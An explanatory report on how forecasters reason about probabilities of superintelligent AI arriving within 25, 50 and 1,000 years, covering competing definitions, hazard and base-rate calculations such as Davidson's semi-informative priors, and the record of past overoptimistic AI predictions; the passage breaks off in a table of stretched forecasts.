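# How forecasters justify probabilities for superintelligent AI within 25, 50 and 1,000 years

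## What is being forecast, and how to read the probabilities

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every cognitive field. No undisputed example exists. Philosophers, computer scientists and professional forecasters have tried for decades to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) might produce one, and their estimates differ widely. A forecaster considering 25, 50 and 1,000 years has to give three probabilities for the same event. Counting from December 2026, these periods end in 2051, 2076 and 3026.

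Each of the three numbers is a credence, meaning the probability a person assigns to a claim given what they know. A credence of 60% expresses how far that person thinks the evidence supports the claim. It cannot be a measured frequency, because nobody can rerun the century many times and count the outcomes. Two people may read the same evidence differently, so their reasons matter as much as their numbers.

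A forecaster can be confident about the 1,000-year probability and unsure about the 25-year one. A geologist, for example, may have no firm view on whether a fault will produce a large earthquake by 2051 and still be almost certain that it will by 3026. The 25-year probability of superintelligence depends heavily on how fast research moves, how much money goes into it and how many hard problems remain. Over 1,000 years the pace of progress hardly matters, and the probability depends on whether superintelligence is possible at all and whether people keep trying to build it. Someone could consistently give 40% for 2051 and 95% for 3026, and someone who suspects superintelligence is impossible could give 5% and 15%.

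### The event and its neighbours

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, from creative scientific work to social skills and good general judgement. It could be, for example, a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not count, because they do worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a conversation.

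Later definitions keep Bostrom's idea but differ in how capable the system must be. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) stays close to Bostrom, defining superintelligence as much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, requires a system more capable than large organisations of people. A system that outperforms a whole research institute presumably also outperforms the institute's best member, so a forecaster cannot coherently give superintelligence a higher probability under the DeepMind definition than under Bostrom's for the same date.

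Most forecasters have tried to predict human-level AI, which would come before superintelligence and could do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Many of them call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has slipped. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses a more exact notion, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined HLMI for the group's first survey as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept that wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents leave out tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and they judge whether machines could do the work, whether or not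 anyone adopts them.

Other surveys define HLMI differently. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stands for human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can perform over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives another definition from a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which HLMI can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Averaging "HLMI dates" across these surveys therefore combines answers to different questions. Here, HLMI has the AI Impacts meaning.

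Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for full automation came out about 70 years after the 50% date for HLMI. This gap is surprising because occupations consist largely of tasks, so HLMI would seem to bring full or nearly full automation. The survey's designers do not know the reason, but they suggest that respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to, or that considering particular occupations first, such as truck driver and surgeon, changed their expectations. Sarma and colleagues, in a text drafted largely by language models and checked by human researchers, mistakenly describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording expressly rules out the deployment requirement.

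Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. It is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it matches people at every task.

A system could meet some of these definitions but not others. Suppose a program in a data centre far surpasses the best specialists in mathematics, law, engineering design, diplomacy and nearly every other intellectual field, while no robot can yet wire a house.

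| Term | What it requires | Does the program qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every cognitive field | Yes |
| Human-level AI | Does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people | Yes |
| HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No: people still wire houses |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | No: electricians remain |
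| Transformative AI | Changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution | Only if its use spreads far enough |

Such a program might soon design the missing robot, but the dates for superintelligence and HLMI would still differ. The program would also fall short of HLMI if running it cost more than employing the specialists it outperformed. Superintelligence could therefore, in principle, come before HLMI.

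The three credences concern when superintelligent AI first exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from the start of measurable social change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

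### Thresholds that blur close up

All these definitions contain vague words such as "nearly" and "greatly". The philosopher Toby Ord defended such thresholds in 2026, arguing that they are useful from a distance even though it is hard to tell exactly when one has been crossed. He used the example of hikers approaching a mountain that rises through cloud, where the cloud is human-level AI and the air above it is superintelligence. From far away, the hikers can plan sensibly for the stretch inside the cloud and the stretch above it, but once mist gathers around them, they cannot say at which step they entered the cloud.

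After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither man specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Even on a single benchmark, Astra's score depended on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

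In November Elon Musk went further and wrote that superintelligence had arrived, but he named no model and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). His objection is partly about robots' physical skill, which a cognitive definition of superintelligence does not require, and partly about learning speed, which it surely does require. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for settling such a dispute.

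Ord prefers to forecast the point of civilisational change, for instance when AI could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, or when it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that these milestones differ from one another and are themselves vague. Ord granted the vagueness but answered that a precise substitute, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, makes the forecast depend on the last 1%, some of which people may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons.

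If the definition of superintelligence is vague, people might disagree by five years about when a machine met it. That could noticeably change the probability of superintelligence by 2051, but it would not change the probability by 3026. The height of the threshold can affect even the 3026 probability, because a forecaster may doubt that AI will ever reach a very high one.

### Reading a cumulative probability

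"Within 50 years" includes the first 25. Each of the three numbers is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by the end of the period, so the numbers cannot fall as the horizon lengthens:

P(25) ≤ P(50) ≤ P(1,000)

The probability that superintelligent AI arrives by 2076 cannot be lower than the probability that it arrives by 2051. Forecasters can break this rule when they base their estimates for the two dates on different evidence. A forecaster who takes 45% for 2051 from a hardware trend and 40% for 2076 from the historical record must revise at least one of them.

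Forecasters often publish a median instead of a probability. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, and an 80% interval runs from the date it reaches 10% to the date it reaches 90%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures model, gave a distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, but he puts only 27% on arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, so a single date would be misleading. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence will more likely than not never arrive has no median, because the cumulative probability never reaches 50%.

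The annual hazard is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose the hazard is the same every year, and call it h. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years in a row is (1 − h)^t. Hence

P(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t

A hazard of 2% a year gives P(25) = 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%, and P(50) = 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Doubling the period does not double the probability, because the second 25 years count only if the first 25 pass without success. They therefore add 40% of the remaining 60%, or 24 points. The formula also explains why the geologist is so confident. A hazard of just 0.5% a year gives about 12% at 25 years and over 99% at 1,000, if we make the strong assumption that it stays constant for all ten centuries.

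Real forecasts seldom have a constant hazard. Ord's distribution for transformative AI has its median in 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. It has a much longer tail than a constant hazard with the same median, which would be about 5.6% a year and would reach a cumulative probability of 90% after about 40 years.

Uncertainty about the hazard is enough to produce that kind of tail. If a forecaster thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 4% or 0.5%, averaging the two resulting probabilities gives about 38% at 25 years and 55% at 50. The second 25 years add only 17 points because reaching 2051 without superintelligence would be evidence that the problem is harder and the lower hazard is the true one. Averaging the two hazards first, to 2.25%, would give 43% and 68%, which is too high. Other considerations, such as growing investment, may push the hazard up over time.

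### Conditions attached to a forecast

Some published probabilities depend on an explicit assumption. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, for the HLMI question, that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, but they did not attach this condition to the question about full automation. The AI Futures forecasters have clarified that their dates assume development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates do not account for a deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current trends in investment and scaling continue.

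A credence about what will actually happen has to allow for the assumption failing. If A is the arrival of superintelligence by some date and C is the condition, then

P(A) = P(A given C) × P(C) + P(A given not C) × (1 − P(C))

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that science continues undisturbed until 2051, and gives superintelligence by then a 60% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The unconditional probability is (0.85 × 0.60) + (0.15 × 0.20), or 54%, which is modestly lower than the 60% conditional on no disruption. The correction for 3026 has to be considered separately, because a thousand years without serious disruption is hard to believe, though a disruption early in the period would leave centuries to recover.

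### From published dates to the three numbers

Hardly any of this literature gives probabilities for superintelligent AI within 25, 50 or 1,000 years. Most published numbers are for human-level AI, or something short of it, by a calendar year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, gives dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AIs for software engineering. One likely reason is that people know what human workers do and can compare a machine with them, whereas it is hard even to write a test for an intellect well beyond the best human in every field.

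Survey forecasts have to be adjusted to match this report's periods, which start in 2026. Half the respondents in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, which end in 2033, 2043 and 2073. The other half gave the number of years until their probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve can give a figure for 2051, which lies between points that many respondents supplied. It can't give a useful figure for 3026, because every gamma curve eventually climbs towards 100%, whatever the respondent believes about the far future.

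The forecast also depends on the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which Bostrom treated as a separate question as early as 1998. If the gap is ten years, the probability of superintelligence by 2051 is the probability of human-level AI by 2041. If the gap is equally likely to be two years or twenty, and does not depend on when human-level AI arrives, the probability is the average of the human-level figures for 2049 and 2031. A gap of that size makes almost no difference to the forecast for 3026, where only the chance that progress permanently stalls below superintelligence still matters. Brain emulation or biological enhancement could add some probability, if the forecaster counts them.

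The starting definition affects this last conversion. Adding a gap to a forecast of human-level cognitive work is reasonable, but adding the same gap to an HLMI forecast may put superintelligence too late, because HLMI also requires cheap machines and, on a literal reading, robots that can do physical work such as wiring a house.

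## Starting from the years of AI research without success

AI became a field of research at a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, and one of its central aims was a machine with general, human-like intelligence. Seventy years of work have not produced an undisputed example. A forecaster can make a first estimate from that record by asking how likely such a long run of failures would be if the problem were easy, hard or extremely hard. This is a base-rate estimate, a probability based on how often similar things have happened, without a detailed model of this case.

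### A coin of unknown bias

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon set out a very simple version in 2011, in which a coin toss each year decides whether AI arrives and nobody knows how the coin is weighted. They rounded the years since Dartmouth up to sixty. If the coin had a 10% chance of landing on "AI" each year, the chance of sixty failures in a row would be 0.9^60, or about 0.18%. With a 1% annual chance of AI, that chance would be about 55%, and with an annual chance of one in a million, it would be over 99.99%.

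Sixty failures therefore nearly rule out the 10% coin, but they favour the one-in-a-million coin over the 1% coin by less than two to one, because both coins make sixty failures unsurprising. Yet the 1% coin gives a 22% chance of success in the next 25 years and near certainty within 1,000, while the one-in-a-million coin gives about 0.1% even within 1,000. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how plausible the forecaster found each coin before the first toss.

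### Laplace's rule and why it misleads here

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed starting from ignorance by treating every possible probability of success, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the probability of success on the next trial is then 1/(n + 2). This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials and using the resulting success rate.

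Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts that he believed the Earth was 5,000 years old, counted 1,826,213 sunrises and put the chance that the sun would fail to rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. Critics called this absurd, but the rule is for someone who knows nothing except the count, and Laplace had added that anyone who understands the astronomy should be far more confident that the sun will rise.

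*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. With 64 failed years by 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. With 70 failed years by the end of 2026, it gives 26% by 2051, 41% by 2076 and 93% by 3026.

Davidson thinks these figures are too high. Laplace's starting point implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Someone familiar with ambitious research would not have believed that in 1956, and correcting the initial optimism lowers every later probability too. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade is 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99%.

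A popular rule of thumb has the same defect. The physicist J. Richard Gott argued that something that has lasted Y years has an even chance of lasting another Y years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* shows that this holds only for someone who can't identify any timescale for the process, past or future. Davidson gives the example of a month-old building. Nobody expects it to come down next month, because people know how long buildings usually last. People also know something about how long hard research takes.

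### Replacing the 50% with something believable

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year of effort. If that probability is 1/N, the forecaster starts with one imaginary success and N − 1 imaginary failures, instead of Laplace's one of each. After k years without success, one of the N + k real and imaginary trials has succeeded, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + k) and the chance of failure is (N + k − 1)/(N + k).

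To find the chance of failing in every one of the next m years after n failed years, multiply these fractions together:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). The probability of at least one success is 1 minus that:

P = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's preferred value is N = 300, and his figures of 64 failed years and 16 years ahead give 16/379, which is the 4% he reports for AGI by 2036. With n = 70, the formula gives these results for the three horizons:

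| First-trial probability | By 2051 | By 2076 | By 3026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 13% | 23% | 86% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 12% | 73% |
| 1/1000 | 2% | 4% | 48% |

For N = 300, for example, the three fractions are 25/394, 50/419 and 1000/1369.

These are all probabilities of human-level AI. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of a human. A forecaster still has to allow for the further step to superintelligence.

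The seventy failures have little effect in this calculation. They lower the chance of success in the coming year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370 with N = 300, and from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,070 with N = 1000. On this model, someone who gives human-level AI a 2% chance by 2051 would have been nearly as pessimistic before 1956, though they may cite the seventy years of failure as their reason. A long record of failure mainly lowers the estimates of people who expected quick success.

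A forecaster who can't choose between the three values of N can average the probabilities they give, but should first adjust the weight on each value to account for the seventy years without success. Seventy failures were more likely if N is 1,000 than if it is 100, so three equal weights become roughly 40% for N = 1,000, 35% for N = 300 and 25% for N = 100. The averages are then 6% within 25 years, 12% within 50 and 66% within 1,000. The first two are about the same as the figures for N = 300, and the third is lower.

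### Where the first-trial probability comes from

With one imaginary success, there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years. A forecaster who chooses N = 300 would therefore have given even odds in 1956 on AGI by 2255. For N = 100 the date is 2055, and for N = 1000 it is 2955. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" in AI research, let alone to give it a probability. These dates help answer that objection, because the forecaster can instead judge how likely success would have seemed within fifty or a hundred years of starting, and calculate N from that.

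To make that judgement, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of similar cases, or reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How much Davidson relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | A little |
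| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The class Davidson trusts most contains eleven scientific and technological efforts that succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his conservative reading allows only a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to N = 300. The 2020 technologies serve as a check on high estimates. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies at once and each has a high annual chance of success, a stream of revolutions should follow, but nobody expects one. Davidson uses the third class to quantify a common doubt about AGI, that its effects would be too enormous to be realistic. He counted two comparably transformative events in history, and AGI in particular must be less likely in any given year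 than a transformative invention of any kind. The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building a general intelligence.

From these comparisons he settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. There is no formula for how closely AGI resembles nuclear power, a mathematical conjecture or the steam engine. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Moving from the bottom of his range to the top raises the 2051 figure from 2% to 13%.

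Davidson's method is also not very sensitive to small changes in the target. If the definition of AGI became slightly harder to meet, a forecaster comparing it with past inventions would probably pick the same N. Moving the target to superintelligence is a larger change, and Davidson says the reference class he relies on most would be less relevant to it.

### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort. Perhaps ten researchers worked on AI in 1956, while some 22,400 published papers on it in 2019. As an alternative, Davidson counts a trial each time the total researcher-years so far grows by 1%.

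The reason for using percentages comes from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. The rate of progress is then

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ says whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. As long as φ is below 1, which evidence from many fields supports, A grows as a fixed power of total researcher-years. Each 1% increase in effort then improves the technology by the same percentage. If each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% increase in effort.

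Davidson set the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. AI has grown faster, and using an estimate of 11% a year, based on the number of published papers, he found that the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. Each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a typical field, for both past failures and future attempts.

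The same assumptions give about 12% for 2051 and 21% for 2076, roughly double the calendar-year figures. A workforce cannot grow by 11% a year for ten centuries, however, so for 3026 we can assume, as Davidson does for the distant future, that it grows until 2100 and then stays constant. After 2100, each further 1% increase in total effort takes longer than the last. The probability by 3026 is then about 38%, lower than the 73% obtained by counting every calendar year equally. A forecaster who uses researcher-years to argue for a high near-term probability should accept the lower long-run probability or explain why research will keep expanding.

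Counting trials by computing power raises the near-term estimate further, because the computation used to train the largest AI systems has grown even faster than the number of researchers. Davidson treats each 1% increase in the largest training run so far as a trial and, after averaging several ways of setting the first-trial probability, gets a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. His overall estimate is 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. It gives equal weight to calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and assigns a 10% chance to AGI being impossible.

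Those figures date from 2021, and part of the period they cover has passed. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, because fewer years would remain and more years of research would have passed without success.

### Objections to the estimate

The start date is partly a matter of choice. Computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000, and someone who thinks earlier attempts were hopeless might count from then. With N = 300, the later start raises the three figures only slightly, to 7%, 13% and 75%. The effect is larger for optimists. With N = 100, the 2051 figure rises from 13% to 17%.

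One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Starting the count then lowers the estimate only moderately if each year is weighted by the pace of technological progress, which was far slower in the ancient world. Under Davidson's weighting, the seven millennia before 1956 equal about 139 modern years. Adding those to the seventy years since 1956 gives probabilities of 5%, 9% and 66% within 25, 50 and 1,000 years for N = 300. Counting every year as a full failed attempt instead gives AGI about a 0.2% chance by 2036, whatever the first-trial probability.

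The estimates also depend, less obviously, on how firmly the forecaster holds the initial belief. Davidson also considers starting with half an imaginary success and half as many imaginary failures, which leaves the first-year chance unchanged but makes each real failure count for more. For N = 300, the results are about 5%, 10% and 58%. This choice barely changes the 25-year figure but lowers the 1,000-year figure by 15 points, and seventy years of data aren't enough to settle which choice is right.

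Every trial in the model also has the same unknown chance of success, although AGI may require several separate achievements. Davidson tried versions that require more than one, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%. Requiring two achievements raised his probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The probability rises because a project with many parts almost never succeeds in its first decades, so more of the fixed 25% falls in later ones.

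These versions assume that the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Suppose instead that the forecaster knows three independent achievements are missing, and that researchers have attempted all three since 1956. Even if Laplace's generous rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of all three is 0.2^3, or 0.8%, so knowing what remains to be done can affect the estimate more than everything else in the calculation.

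The estimate leaves out that knowledge. It counts a year in which the best programs could barely play draughts and a year in which they write working software as one failure each. When Davidson wrote, he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the AI systems of the time were clearly far from running a company or doing scientific research. It may now make them too low, since people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, a dispute that would have been hard to imagine in 1970. A forecaster who believes that recent systems are close to human-level should treat 6% by 2051 as a starting point and raise it substantially.

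### Who carries the burden of proof

How far a forecaster should move from the starting estimate depends partly on how strong the evidence has to be. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky discusses the common reaction that predicting an AI-driven upheaval this century is "too wild" to accept without extraordinary evidence. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had published Davidson's study. He estimated the probability of AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at above 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

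Karnofsky replies that the "wild" reaction rests on some simple base rate, and that the obvious base rates do not make his forecast very improbable. He argues that this century is more likely to be the most important than one picked at random from the huge number humanity may live through, because it comes very soon after the first computers and the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. Steady growth of a few per cent a year also looks normal only if one ignores the long acceleration before it. He cites Davidson's central estimates, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, and calls them "not much lower" than his own.

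A probability of 13% means odds of nearly seven to one against, and 50% means even odds. To move from 13% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if the AI arrives by 2060 as if it does not. Karnofsky is right that this burden is not enormous, because good evidence about a technology can be that strong, but it is still considerable.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that forecasters should begin with long-run patterns and let arguments about the particular case change the result only a little, because there is almost no evidence that people can predict the distant future well. He expects the centuries-long automation of physical and intellectual work to continue. Machines may go from poor to far better than humans at one kind of task in a few years, but moving to the next kind is slow. He also expects AI systems to stay narrow, because inventors nearly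 always produce specialised tools, which tend to do their job better than general-purpose ones. He grants that AI may be different and that the possibility deserves serious precautions.

Karnofsky and MacAskill both use base rates, but they compare AI with different things. Karnofsky treats it as a young research programme with fast-growing resources, and such programmes sometimes succeed within decades. MacAskill treats it as part of a very long history of specialised machines. Some of his evidence has weakened since he gave it. He pointed out that AI systems had been very narrow and that self-driving cars were progressing slowly, but a single language model can now write software, translate and solve mathematical problems. His general warning about long-range prediction does not depend on those examples.

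Their disagreement matters most for the 2051 and 2076 forecasts. If machines keep taking over one kind of intellectual work after another, as MacAskill expects, they could be doing most of it by 3026 even if progress is slow.

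## Correcting for past overoptimism about AI

Several founders of AI research expected human-level machines within a few decades, but were wrong. Many people conclude that current forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. How much to lower today's probabilities depends on how wrong the early forecasts were, whether most researchers shared them, and whether forecasters still err in the same direction.

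### The early predictions

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of the famous predictions to their original sources. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was then 33, and he died in 2016. In 1967 he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation.

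Fewer people put a date on superintelligence itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. Eight years later, he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his earlier date. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still about four years away.

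Muehlhauser found that enthusiasm about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate how strong it was. For example, Simon's 1960 prediction comes from a passage about the division of labour, in which he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. He probably did not mean that machines would be cheaper than people at every task, but he was still wrong about what machines could do by 1980.

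The most quoted prediction, which *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970, may have been made up. He was reported as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon alone. Minsky later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981.

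By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was. Investment boomed again in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The popular belief that researchers have promised human-level AI every few years since 1956 is therefore wrong for about two decades of that period.

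### Michie's survey

Famous predictions come from people who chose to make them. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest known survey on the subject, which covered a wider group, British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years.

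Accounts of the survey disagree on details. Muehlhauser cites a total of 67 scientists, while Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives only 25% for more than 50 years. Since 42% of 63 people is about 26, the 25% may be a headcount mislabelled as a percentage.

Grace puts the median answer at fifty years, longer than the median in nearly all later surveys up to 2015. The form seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some respondents may have rounded 35 up to 50. Even so, these scientists were much less optimistic than Simon or Good. The fifty years ended in 2022, so on most definitions the median respondent was too optimistic, but so far only by a few years.

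### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-comparable abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which a predictor gave AI a 50% chance if they stated one, and the median answer in a survey. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

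The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Yet 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over anyone else and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones. They rejected another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

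Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong because they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% from other AI researchers, 47% from futurists and 13% from everyone else. These very sparse data suggest that the cluster is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI.

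AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a subtler fault in the argument from failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, three groups of 10-year predictions, two of 20-year predictions and one of 30-year predictions have failed. Half the failures are 10-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Failed predictions should therefore be shorter on average than the whole collection, even if forecasters never change their habits. If the two sets have similar lengths, recent forecasters must have changed their habits, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

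AI Impacts also cut the database from 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. The six made before 1980 do look unusually optimistic, since all of them put AI less than the median of 30 years away. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 0.5^6, or 1.6%. The cleaned database is still narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from a single series of interviews, the earliest AI scientists and a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s.

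Forecasters who keep predicting AI the same number of years away are not necessarily biased. A forecaster who gives AI a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, will always put the median about 34 years away, whether in 1990 or 2020. In Davidson's base-rate model, the median date moves two years later for every year without success, from 2255 in 1956 to 2395 now. A receding date is evidence of error only if the forecaster claimed to know something specific, such as how much work remained.

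### Stretching the waiting time

The simplest correction assumes that progress takes longer than forecasters expect and multiplies every waiting time by the same factor. If the hazard is constant and the median is M years away, the chance that AI has still not arrived halves every M years. Hence

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/M)

Doubling a 10-year median to 20 years changes the three credences as follows:

| Horizon | 10-year median | 20-year median |
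|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 82% | 58% |
| 50 years | 97% | 82% |
| 1,000 years | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A forecaster who doubles a 40-year median to 80 years lowers the probability of superintelligence from 35% to 19% within 25 years and from 58% to 35% within 50, but still gives over 99.9% within 1,000. The corrected 50-year figure equals the original 25-year figure because everything now takes twice as long. Stretching the timeline doesn't account for doubt about whether superintelligence will ever arrive, so a forecaster with that doubt has to lower the 1,000-year probability separately.

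Past predictions are of little help in choosing the factor, because the time elapsed since a failed prediction gives only the minimum factor that could have made it correct. The table is based on the assumption that what each forecaster had in mind has still not arrived at the end of 2026, and it uses the middle of Vinge's window as his date.

| Prediction | Expected wait | Time elapsed | Smallest stretch |
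|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | 16 years | 64 years | 4.0 |
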